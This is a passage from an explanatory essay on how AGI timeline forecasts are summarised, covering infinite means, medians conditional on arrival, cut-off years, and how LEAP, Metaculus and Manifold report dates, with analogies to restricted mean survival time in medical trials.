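If the first trial has a 1/*N* chance of success and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Davidson's central choices are *N* = 300 and *v* = 1. *N* comes from loose comparisons with other ambitious technologies, inventions that transformed society, and mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. Davidson chose *v* mainly because it lowers the forecaster's confidence by a reasonable amount after a run of failures. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by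 2036 is about 4%.

The number of trials until the first success follows a beta-geometric distribution, the discrete version of the gamma model above. With one virtual success, the chance of still having no AGI *t* years after 2020 is 363/(363 + *t*). This has the same form as 70/(70 + *t*), but *b* is larger because the forecaster expected AGI to be hard even before anyone had tried.

The number of virtual successes corresponds to *a*, so the mean is infinite when that number is 1 or less. Davidson prefers values from 0.5 to 1, and would be surprised if other people preferred values far outside 0.5 to 2. Within that wider range, the choice barely affects the near-term forecast but determines whether the mean is finite. With *N* = 300, going from one virtual success to two raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.7%, but changes the mean wait, counted from 2020, from infinite to about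 660 years.

Davidson has a good reason for wanting a heavy tail. A forecaster who never updated on failure would still put the chance of success next year at 1 in 300 after 10,000 years of failed research, which is hard to believe. But a forecaster who does update has to give very long waits a meaningful probability. With *N* = 300, the probability that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort is 3% with one virtual success and 12% with half of one.

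The tail is heavier still if each trial is a percentage increase in research. Davidson calculates what happens if the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. After that, each further 1% increase in their total work takes longer than the last, so trials become steadily rarer. The resulting probability that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years of effort is 41%. Probably no one would believe this after careful thought. This probability would determine any average, even though it follows from a choice Davidson made with the next few decades in mind.

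The headline forecast mixes several versions of the model. The three trial definitions start with 30% weight each, and the remaining 10% goes to AGI being impossible. Davidson then adjusts the weights to account for AGI not having arrived by 2020. The central result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The low-end inputs give 1% and 5%, and the high-end inputs give 18% and 35%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) expresses the central forecast as dates, with a 10% chance of arrival by about 2044 and a median after 2100.

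The weight this mixture gives to AGI being impossible is enough to make its mean infinite. Without that weight, the heavy tails would still make the mean infinite. Giving most of the weight to models with finite means wouldn't help, because the mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the means of its parts, and any positive weight on an infinite mean makes that average infinite.

These probabilities are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems could do, and recommended adjusting the result for it. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, for a broadly similar milestone, gave a 76% chance of arrival by January 2037. Updating Davidson's model only on more years without AGI instead lowers its central estimate for 2036, from 8% to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025.

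### Finite averages that depend on a few cases

A lognormal wait always has a finite mean, equal to the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the log standard deviation. In the invented forecast, if AGI arrives, the median wait is 10 years and σ is 1, so the mean wait is 16.5 years. About 69% of these waits are shorter than the mean. About 5% are longer than fifty years, but they account for 27% of the mean.

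The mean also grows quickly as the forecaster becomes less certain. If the median stays at 10 years, raising σ from 1 to 1.5 moves the mean from 16.5 years to 31, and raising it to 2 moves the mean to 74.

The previous section's alternative forecast, in which AGI is certain to arrive, almost matches the invented one over the next twenty years. Its mean is 31 years, while the invented forecast's mean is infinite if it includes "never" and 16.5 years if it leaves "never" out. So two forecasters who nearly agree about the next twenty years can report very different averages.

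A simulation can estimate a finite mean, even a sensitive one. The average of 1,000 waits drawn from the lognormal part of the invented forecast will usually be within a year and a half of the true mean, 16.5 years, and more draws will bring it closer. The forecast 70/(70 + *t*) has an infinite mean, and the average of 1,000 draws from it is typically about 540 years, while the average of a million draws is about 1,020. Every batch has a finite average, so a user can't tell from a single result that the true mean is infinite. The warning sign is an average that keeps rising as the number of draws grows.

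### What simulation code does with "never"

A simulation has to stop at some date, and runs that have not reached the milestone by then have no arrival date. Unless the programmer chooses how to handle these runs, the software's default settings apply.

The code may drop these runs and average the rest, which gives 2033 for the ten futures with one "never". It may instead cap them by recording AGI as arriving in the last simulated year. The average then depends on when the simulation stops. It is 2040 if the simulation stops in 2100 and 2050 if it stops in 2200. Some programs store "never" as a placeholder such as the year 9999. If nobody removes the placeholder before averaging, the result is 2830.

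The code may also return no usable number. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, returns "not a number" for the ordinary mean of a list that contains a blank, and infinity if an entry is infinite. This is inconvenient, but it makes the problem visible. Pandas, another Python library, skips blanks by default, so a programmer who records late or missing arrivals as blanks can drop them all without meaning to.

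A report of an average date should therefore also state how many runs ended without AGI and how the code treated them. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether an average of 2033 comes from a simulation in which AGI arrived in every run, or from one in which it arrived in ten runs out of a hundred and the code dropped the other ninety.

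## Medians with and without the condition that AGI arrives

A median avoids the problem that "never" causes for an average, because it depends only on when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, not on how far the right tail extends. But anyone who gives "never" some probability has two medians. The unconditional median is the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, counting the futures in which it never does. The conditional median counts only the futures in which AGI arrives, so it is usually earlier. Forecasters publish both kinds, and readers can rarely tell from a headline which one is being reported.

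### Converting one median into the other

Let *p* be the probability that AGI never arrives, and let G(*t*) be the probability that it arrives within *t* years, given that it arrives at some point. AGI arrives in only a share 1 − *p* of all futures, so the cumulative probability is

F(*t*) = (1 − *p*) × G(*t*).

The unconditional median is the time at which F(*t*) = 0.5. Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives

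G(*t*) = 0.5/(1 − *p*).

The unconditional median is a higher percentile of the dates given arrival. In the invented forecast, *p* is 0.2, so it is the 62.5th percentile, because 0.5/0.8 is 0.625. In a normal distribution, the 62.5th percentile is 0.319 standard deviations above the mean. The waits given arrival are lognormal with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 1, so the unconditional median is 10 × e^0.319, or 13.8 years.

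Other percentiles work in the same way, with the desired level in place of 0.5:

| Percentile | Wait given arrival | Wait counting "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 25th | 5.1 years | 6.1 years |
| 50th | 10 years | 13.8 years |
| 75th | 19.6 years | 46 years |
| 79th | 22 years | 94 years |
| 90th | 36 years | none |

The early percentiles hardly change, but the late ones move by decades. The right-hand column has no 90th percentile because G would have to be 0.9/0.8, and it can't exceed 1. Someone in 2026 who turned the conditional figure of 36 years into "a 90% chance by 2062" would overstate the probability, which is 72%.

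The median disappears in the same way once *p* exceeds one half. If we keep the lognormal part of the invented forecast and raise only *p*, the unconditional median is 17.6 years at 30%, 26 years at 40%, 38 years at 45% and 79 years at 49%. At exactly 50%, the cumulative probability of arrival approaches 50% but never reaches it. The conditional median is 10 years in every case, and would still be 10 years if the forecaster were 95% sure that AGI would never arrive.

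The gap between the two medians is also wider when the forecaster is less certain about the date, because the curve then rises less steeply around its middle. With *p* at 20% and a conditional median of 10 years, the unconditional median is 11 years if the log standard deviation is 0.3, but almost 19 years if it is 2.

A conditional median also gives one exact point on the full curve. At that date G is 0.5, so F is (1 − *p*)/2, whatever the shape of the forecast. If a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and a conditional median of ten years, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 40%. Finding the unconditional median requires more information, because it depends on how the forecast spreads probability over dates after the conditional median.

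### The expert panel's 2050

One of the most prominent AGI forecasts of 2026 is a conditional median from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP as monthly surveys of the general public and of experts such as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments.

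Wave 8 of the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked respondents for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year they expected this to happen, if it did. To count as AGI, a system must meet the cost limit mentioned in the first section, be commercially available, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

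The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree on this before 2100. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% removes the condition:

| By | Given agreement before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

The unconditional curve reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those two points puts the median at about 2057, seven years after the published date. The true curve probably rises faster near the start of that period, which would make the median a year or so earlier.

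Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The institute's summary has no quartiles for them. If their dates are as spread out as the experts', their unconditional median is around 2054.

The remaining 20% covers both agreement after 2100 and no agreement ever. The split between the two does not affect the 2057 estimate, because the curve crosses 50% long before 2100. It would affect the median conditional on AGI ever arriving, which would be 2050 if the whole 20% meant "never" and 2057 if it all meant "after 2100".

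In the heading above these results, the institute says only that most experts expect AGI before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by ...". The text below states the condition, but anyone who reads only the heading will think that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050, when the figure is closer to 40%. A footnote adds to the confusion by defining the milestone as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile, and the institute does not explain the difference.

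Even the 40% is only approximate, because the two numbers behind it are medians across respondents, and the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. Consider three invented experts:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, given arrival before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Expert B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Expert C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
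| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three experts' actual probabilities is 25%. Other combinations of answers make the product too low. The product equals the actual median if the experts rank in the same order on both questions, meaning those who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner. This seems roughly plausible, since both answers depend on how hard they think AGI is to build. The institute could remove the uncertainty by multiplying each respondent's own answers before taking the median.

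The survey's 2050 date refers to when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after a company first builds it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project, so respondents forecasting later dates have to imagine what such a panel would think.

An earlier wave asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute wrongly reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone could be sure that the slowest scenario would get the most votes and still expect 40% of the panel to choose another. The institute revised its report after readers objected. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

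There is some evidence that the panel was too cautious about the near future. When the survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. An error about the next few months is a reason to expect earlier dates from later waves of the survey, but it doesn't show that 2050 is wrong.

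### How a lower chance of AGI can produce an earlier date

The median arrival time conditional on AGI arriving can move closer even as a forecaster becomes less confident that AGI will ever arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving in 10 years, a 45% chance of arriving in 60 years and a 20% chance of never arriving. After seeing new evidence, they move 20 percentage points from "60 years" to "never". Their conditional median drops from 60 years to 10, although their probability that AGI ever arrives has fallen from 80% to 60%.

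| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 10 years | 35% | 35% |
| Arrival in 60 years | 45% | 25% |
| No arrival | 20% | 40% |
| Conditional median | 60 years | 10 years |
| Conditional mean | 38.1 years | 30.8 years |
| Unconditional median | 60 years | 60 years |

Before the change, AGI arrives in 80% of futures. It arrives early in 35% of futures, which is 44% of those with AGI, so the conditional median falls among the late arrivals. After the change, AGI arrives in only 60% of futures, and the early arrivals make up 58% of those, so the conditional median now falls among the early arrivals, 50 years sooner. This happens even though the chance of AGI within 10 years is unchanged and the chance within 60 years has fallen from 80% to 60%.

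The unconditional median, by contrast, can't move earlier if the cumulative probability of AGI is no higher at any date than it was before. But it can stay the same when the forecast changes, as it does here while the probability of "never" doubles. If slightly more than ten more percentage points moved to "never", the median would go straight from 60 years to not existing.

The example exaggerates the size of the jump because it has only two possible arrival dates, but smooth forecasts behave the same way. Suppose the person with the invented forecast becomes convinced that a catastrophe or permanent ban will stop AGI if it hasn't arrived within 30 years. The probability they gave to arrival after year 30 moves to "never", which rises from 20% to 31%. The conditional median falls from 10 years to 8.4, and the unconditional median stays at 13.8. The conditional median falls for the same reason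 as in the race between AGI and a permanent block, where the block mostly removes futures in which AGI would have arrived late.

The same thing could happen to the LEAP figures. Suppose experts in a later wave ruled out AGI arriving between 2065 and 2100, but left their forecasts for earlier dates unchanged. The chance of AGI before 2100 would fall from 80% to 60%. The new conditional median would be the date at which the old unconditional curve reached 30%, which is about 2044, halfway between 2039 and 2050. Although the experts had only become more doubtful about late arrival, a journalist could report that they had brought AGI forward by more than five years.

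This is a good reason to print the arrival probability next to every conditional median, and to compare both when a forecast changes. Conditional medians are still useful. Someone designing safety rules for AGI may reasonably ask how long they have if it comes, because the rules will have no use otherwise. A pension fund deciding how far to rely on human wages in 2050 also needs to count the futures without AGI.

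### What a single median leaves out

Reducing Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast to a single date loses more information than ignoring the condition that AGI arrives. The distribution is lopsided, with its peak in 2028, its median in 2030 and its 90th percentile after 2050. Kokotajlo placed 24% of the probability after January 2037. Even if all of that had meant "never", the median given arrival would have been about the end of 2029, only a year earlier than the unconditional median. The LEAP medians differ by seven years because the LEAP curve rises much more slowly.

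Ord argues in the Forethought essay that no single number sums up Kokotajlo's distribution. Its only distinctive point is the peak, and Kokotajlo thought it unlikely that AGI would arrive by then. The median is usually a better choice, but here it falls at an unremarkable point on the curve. Ord imagines explaining the distribution to an intelligent policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will come, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance that it falls outside even that range. Ord admits that this undersells the forecast but considers it a much better summary than "4 years".

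Part of the objection is that academics may intend a named year as a median, but Ord thinks most listeners treat it as a deadline, after which they can complain that the prediction failed. If the year passes without AGI, the forecasters lose credibility, and so may others who share their concerns. Ord expects this to happen in 2027 because so many people have heard of the AI 2027 scenario. Seven months after publishing *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely and that their medians were somewhat later.

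Planning also depends on the spread of a forecast, which a median doesn't show. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, AGI was most likely to arrive in the next US presidential term, with a 35% chance. A government that planned only for that term would be unprepared for an earlier arrival and would miss the opportunities that a later one offers, such as training researchers or building up a new field. Ord gives an example from their own work. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving sooner than that. The book may come out too late, but it is probably still worth writing. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100, and a reader could not work out the one in five chance from the median alone.

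The median is useful because it is easy to compute, easy to compare between forecasts of the same milestone, and easy to track as a forecaster's views change over many years. AI Futures Project used medians to reconstruct how its members' views had changed since 2018 because it had more past data for medians than for any other statistic. To show how much expectations have shortened, Ord's own essay reproduces a chart in which the typical forecast wait for AGI on Metaculus falls from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. A sequence of full distributions would make the same trend much harder to see.

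Kokotajlo's record shows both the value of tracking a median and the care it requires:

| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | Median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 |

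The two oldest entries are Lifland's rough guesses at the medians that Kokotajlo's forecasts might imply. Kokotajlo had given a 30% chance, and later a 40% chance, of human-level AI by 2040. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", a different milestone from AGI. The entries from 2022 on are more consistent. In them, Kokotajlo's median moves three to four years later by January 2026 and then about two years earlier within seven months.

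In its April 2026 update, AI Futures Project reported that the AGI medians of both Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved earlier by about a year and a half. The August figure comes from a reader who quoted Kokotajlo's forecast page in a comment on the project's blog. The same reader reported that Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved later, from 2027 to 2028, and that the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. The group's later Q3.5 update put that chance at 35% to 65%. Because that range includes 50%, the median could fall before or after the start of 2028.

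Medians for the same milestone can also be close together while the forecasts behind them are very different. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
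| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three medians span a little over two years, while the 90th percentiles span forty years. Halstead and Kokotajlo agree on the early dates but differ by two decades on the late ones. All nine dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which is different from assuming that the milestone arrives. A reader who expects political delay can't correct for it by putting a no-arrival probability into the formula, because delay changes the arrival dates.

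Three percentiles are a reasonable compromise between a single number and a full curve. American universities publish quartiles of their students' test scores, and applicants seem able to use them. For AGI forecasts, the LEAP quartiles let a reader estimate the unconditional median. With only "80%" and "2050", a reader could work out the 40% chance by 2050 but couldn't estimate that median.

Medians can also make a disagreement look larger than the people involved consider it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, while Erdil's median was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Patel had expected a debate, but the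 two agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

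## How a cut-off year changes the headline figure

Surveys, simulations and forecasting platforms all stop at some cut-off year, so anyone who summarises a forecast has to decide whether to drop the probability beyond that year, count it as if it fell on that year, or report it separately. For the invented forecast, dropping it never gives an average wait above 16.5 years, while counting it at the cut-off gives an average of 15 or 213 years, depending on the cut-off. Reporting it separately avoids both distortions.

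### Dropping, capping or reporting the rest

Truncation drops every case after the cut-off year, including "never", and rescales the rest to 100%. If the cut-off is *H* years away, the truncated cumulative probability is

F(*t*)/F(*H*), for *t* up to *H*.

A truncated median is a conditional forecast that assumes AGI arrives by the cut-off year. The LEAP experts' date of 2050 is a truncated median with a cut-off of 2100.

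A truncated median always falls before the cut-off, even if the forecaster thinks AGI will probably arrive later. The invented forecast gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, but if we truncate it at five years, its median wait is 3.1 years.

Capping keeps every case but enters the late and never cases as if AGI arrived in the cut-off year. The average of these capped waits is the restricted mean. It equals the area under S(*t*), the probability that AGI has not yet arrived, up to the cut-off:

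restricted mean = ∫₀^*H* S(*t*) d*t*.

The restricted mean can't be more than *H*, so it is always finite. It is also the expected number of years without AGI in the next *H* years, which could be useful to an institution funded for exactly that long.

The remaining option is an open category. The forecaster reports F(*t*) unchanged up to the cut-off and labels the rest of the probability "later or never". With a cut-off of 25 years, the invented forecast has a median of 13.8 years, a 34% chance of "later or never", and a 90th percentile of "after the cut-off". Capping would put the 90th percentile at exactly 25 years, or at exactly 75 if the range were 75 years long. A percentile that falls exactly at the end of the range may therefore be a result of capping.

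Names for these methods vary, so readers have to check whether a source dropped its late cases or kept them. For example, *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs*, a 2026 paper on medical trials, uses "truncated" for a survival time that is capped in the sense used here.

### One forecast with three cut-offs

The table applies these methods to the invented forecast, with all waits in years:

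| Cut-off | Chance of arrival by then | Truncated median | Truncated mean | Restricted mean | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 66% | 8.0 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| 75 | 78% | 9.7 | 14.2 | 27.5 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.0 | 16.5 | 213 | 13.8 |

As the range gets longer, the truncated median approaches 10 years and the truncated mean approaches 16.5 years, which are the median and mean if AGI arrives at some point. The truncated median stays below 13.8 years because truncation excludes the "never" cases, however long the range is.

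The restricted mean keeps growing. Adding a year to the range adds a strip of area one year wide and S(*H*) high. The strip adds 0.34 years when the cut-off is 25 years away and 0.22 when it is 75 years away. Once almost all the possible arrivals have happened, S(*H*) is just the no-arrival probability, so every further year adds 0.2. For long ranges, the restricted mean is close to

0.8 × 16.5 + 0.2 × *H*.

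With a cut-off at 1,000 years, futures with AGI contribute 13 years to the mean and futures without it contribute 200. The contribution from futures without AGI grows without limit as the cut-off moves later, so the ordinary mean, which has no cut-off, is infinite.

Extending the range doesn't change the unconditional median, because the cumulative curve reaches 50% after 13.8 years and the extension adds only to the curve beyond the old cut-off. This holds only if the range includes the median. With a cut-off of 12 years, capping would give a median of 12, which is just the cut-off, while an open category would correctly give "more than 12 years".

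A restricted mean with a short range can still be a good summary. An earlier section compared the invented forecast with one in which AGI is certain to arrive, and the two were almost the same for the first twenty years. Their restricted means at 25 years differ by about a month. At 75 years, the mean is 27.5 years for the invented forecast and 23.4 years for the other, and at 1,000 years the means are 213 and 31 years. The longer the range, the more the comparison depends on the no-arrival probability, which is the part of the forecast with the least evidence.

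### How medical trials use restricted means

Medical statisticians use the restricted mean to compare treatments. Trials usually report a hazard ratio, the death rate in the treatment group divided by the rate in the control group. This works well if the ratio stays the same over time. But surgery, for example, may cause extra deaths at first and help the survivors later, so a single ratio describes neither period. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend comparing average survival up to a fixed date instead. The difference between the two restricted means is the area between the two survival curves, which is the average time that patients gain within the period.

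They tried this on four cancer trials, including ASTEC, which tested surgery for endometrial cancer. After 6.1 years, 72% of the ASTEC patients were still alive, so the trial had no median survival time, but its restricted means were 5.39 years in the control group and 5.28 in the surgery group. An AGI forecast that gives "never" more than 50% likewise has no median but has a restricted mean for any cut-off.

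A restricted mean also shows how large a difference is in practice. The hazard ratios in ASTEC and in OE02, a trial in oesophageal cancer, were about equally far from "no effect", though in opposite directions. Over five years, the average difference in survival was about one month in ASTEC and three and a half months in OE02. The difference was smaller in ASTEC because many more of its patients survived the whole five years under either treatment.

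### Why the cut-off has to come first

The evidence from a trial can look stronger or weaker depending on the cut-off. In OE02 it weakened steadily as Royston and Parmar moved the cut-off later. At 10.8 years, the restricted means no longer differed significantly (*p* = 0.08), although the conventional test gave *p* = 0.03. A researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could pick whichever favoured the treatment. To prevent this, Royston and Parmar want the main analysis to use a cut-off fixed in advance, with other cut-offs explored separately.

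Later work mostly agrees. *On Sample Size Determination for Augmented Tests* says that trials meant to confirm a treatment's effect should state the cut-off in their protocol. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* advises matching the cut-off to the clinical question and ensuring that enough patients are still under observation at that point. It gives the example of the CANVAS trial, where doctors mainly wanted to know about the first six months. However, *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a proof that the usual calculations remain valid for some cut-offs chosen from the data, though this doesn't make it safe to try many cut-offs and publish the best one.

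The choice of cut-off can reverse the order of two AGI forecasts. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive in exactly 5 years and a 50% chance that it never will, while another is sure that it will arrive in exactly 20 years. With a cut-off of 20 years, their restricted means are 12.5 and 20 years, so the first forecaster seems to expect AGI sooner. With a cut-off of 50 years, the means are 27.5 and 20 years, so the second does. The means are equal when the cut-off is 35 years.

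Anyone comparing forecasts should therefore choose the cut-off before looking at them, and base it on something unrelated to the forecasts, such as the period a plan or budget covers. They should also state the cut-off next to the result. Readers can't interpret "an average wait of 27.5 years" unless they know that waits longer than 75 years were counted as 75.

### Open and closed bounds on Metaculus

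Many Metaculus date questions have an open category. Metaculus recommends closed bounds only where no result outside them is possible. Its example is a candidate's vote share, which can have closed bounds at 0% and 100%. If the range is only 30% to 70%, the bounds should be open, even if a result outside them is unlikely.

If an AGI question had closed bounds, each forecaster would have to decide how to handle the chance that AGI arrives after the cut-off year or never. Someone who put that chance at 34% could spread it across the whole range, which amounts to truncation, or put it near the end, which amounts to capping. Readers of the pooled result could not tell how many forecasters had used each method.

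When Metaculus first introduced open bounds, it calculated the out-of-range probability from the share of a forecaster's curve that lay beyond the bound, according to its announcement, *Numerical question updates*. Forecasters couldn't choose that probability directly. The curve was a single logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly fatter tails.

This made some reasonable beliefs impossible to enter. On a question with a 25-year range and an evenly spaced time axis, a forecaster who expects AGI in about 10 years, with a 50% chance that it takes between 8 and 12, would get an out-of-range probability below 0.03%. If they also believed there was a 20% chance of AGI never arriving, they would have to widen the curve until 20% of it lay beyond the 25-year bound. With the centre kept at 10 years, the curve's lower quartile would then fall almost two years in the past.

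Metaculus later let forecasters combine up to five logistic curves and give each one a weight. A forecaster could then put 80% on a narrow curve around 10 years and the other 20% on a second curve past the upper bound. So a low out-of-range probability on an older question may reflect the software's limits as much as what people believed.

### How Metaculus scores a result beyond the range

Metaculus scores a date forecast by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the correct date, so forecasters score well if their curve was high at that date. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform adds a small, even amount of probability across every curve, so that a forecaster who ruled out the correct date gets a bad but finite score. The "Baseline" score compares a forecast with a flat curve, and the "Peer" score compares it with other people's forecasts.

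A forecast earns the same points for any result beyond an open upper bound. In the announcement of open bounds, the example was a question about supersonic transport with a range ending in 2030, where a later result could "be considered 'never'". This is harmless for scoring, but it becomes a problem if someone later reads the result as evidence that the event never happened.

The Super Heavy question from the first section, *When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?* (2021), shows the difference. Its 97 forecasters gave a median of 26 September 2021, but the booster did not fly until 20 April 2023 (Davis, 2023, *SpaceX's Starship test flight succeeds despite not reaching orbit*), almost thirteen months after the question's range ended.

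Suppose a researcher used old Metaculus questions to study how long space projects take. Dropping this question would leave out a flight that happened, and capping it at the cut-off date would record the flight 387 days too early. The question's actual result, "later than 29 March 2022", is correct, and would still be correct if SpaceX had cancelled the rocket.

Metaculus' question *When will a SpaceX Starship reach orbit?* (2021) shows how much a small out-of-range probability can matter. The pooled forecast had a median of May 2022 and gave only a 0.3% chance to dates after 1 January 2025, the end of the question's range. Starship had not reached orbit by then, and the forecast got a Baseline score of −125.7 (the worst possible is −230). Its Peer score was +45.5, so it still did better than the typical individual forecaster.

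Metaculus' *When will the first successful launch of a Starship second stage* (2021) asked about the first reuse of a second stage. The range ended at the end of 2021, and the pooled forecast gave a later date a probability of 11.3%. This question also resolved as later, but here the Baseline score was +54.9, even though forecasters had considered a date within the range almost eight times as likely. Metaculus averages scores over the life of a question, so the final percentages do not determine them exactly. Still, someone who expects an event within the range has good reason to leave a meaningful probability outside it.

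### The AGI question that runs to 2199

That incentive is weak in the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It opened in August 2020 and its range ends in late December 2199, so if AGI never arrives, nobody forecasting today will live to see it scored.

The long range also weakens the incentive to get near-term dates right. If a question resolves early, Metaculus averages in a score of zero for the time left until the scheduled closing date. If AGI arrives in November 2030, the question will have been open for about ten of its 179 years, so even someone who had forecast from the first day would keep only about 6% of their average score. People may still forecast carefully out of interest or for their reputation, but the points add little incentive.

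The pooled forecast put 1.7% beyond 2199 in February 2025. Its main figures have changed as follows:

| Date of reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

By early December 2026 the median had moved back to 15 April 2030, within two weeks of where it had been in February 2025. The middle half of the forecast narrowed from 11.5 years to 8.5 between the two readings in the table. The median wait fell from about 5 years in February 2025 to less than 3.5 in December 2026, mostly because time had passed.

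The 1.7% hardly affects the median. Truncating the February 2025 forecast at 2199 would make its 49.15th percentile the new median, which is probably one to three months earlier. The 1.7% affects the mean much more. If we cap the forecast at the end of 2199, the 1.7% contributes three years to the average wait. If the range ran to 2999 and the whole 1.7% meant "never", it would contribute almost seventeen years.

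A range can leave out early dates too. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* uses a looser definition of AGI and has a range that is open at both ends. In December 2024, the pooled forecast had 1.0% of its probability after the start of 2200 and 0.4% before 27 March 2020. The 0.4% may be a side effect of fitting smooth curves rather than a sign that anyone thought such a system already existed in 2020.

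Dates that have already passed raise a similar problem. On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile on that question was 23 September 2026, so at least a quarter of the Metaculus forecast's probability was in the past. Forecasters may suspect that judges will decide an existing system met the criteria, or some may not have updated their forecasts. A reader who is certain that no existing system qualifies can drop the past dates and rescale. This moves the median later, from September 2027 to some time in 2028, whereas cutting off the latest dates always moves it earlier.

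### A market that reports an average

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, reports an average date instead of a median. In *AGI When?*, traders bet on the year when an AI will pass a demanding Turing test, where judges question it at length and try to tell it apart from humans. In March 2026 the headline was "2,036 expected", which is the average of all the years on offer, weighted by the probability traders give each one.

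According to its description, the market is meant to find the traders' median forecast. One trader noticed that the headline at the time was 2031, even though the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 came to 62%, which would put the median in 2029 or earlier. Another trader explained that the headline was a weighted sum.

The headline is also capped. The last available year is 2049, which traders treat as "2049 or later". In the second trader's example of the sum, 2049 had a probability of 3%. Counting that 3% as 2099 instead would make the headline a year and a half later, with no change in anyone's beliefs about the years before 2049.

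A single trader can also move an average more easily than a median. A commenter on an earlier version of the Manifold market complained of "wild swings of expected value" and noted that 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 2030 to 2043 adds 1.3 years to the average but doesn't change the median if it is already before 2030.

Manifold has a copy of the Metaculus AGI question with the same criteria, so the two can be compared directly. In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a headline of 2036.38, more than five years later than the Metaculus median in October. The gap could come from comparing a capped average with a median, rather than from disagreement between the two groups. Suppose the October Metaculus forecast were roughly lognormal, with the published median and a spread that matches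 the quartiles. If dates after 2100, the year the Manifold market closes, were counted as 2100, its average would also be in 2036.

The close match is partly luck, because the Manifold market had only 23 traders, the two readings are six months apart, and the real Metaculus curve is not exactly lognormal. Still, the difference between a median and a capped mean is enough to explain the whole gap.

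News reports can present an average as a median. The Information reported that Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036, which would make 2036 the median. But if the date came from the headline of *AGI When?*, it was an average, and traders probably saw a better than even chance of AGI before 2036.

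## How surveys collect and combine answers of "never"

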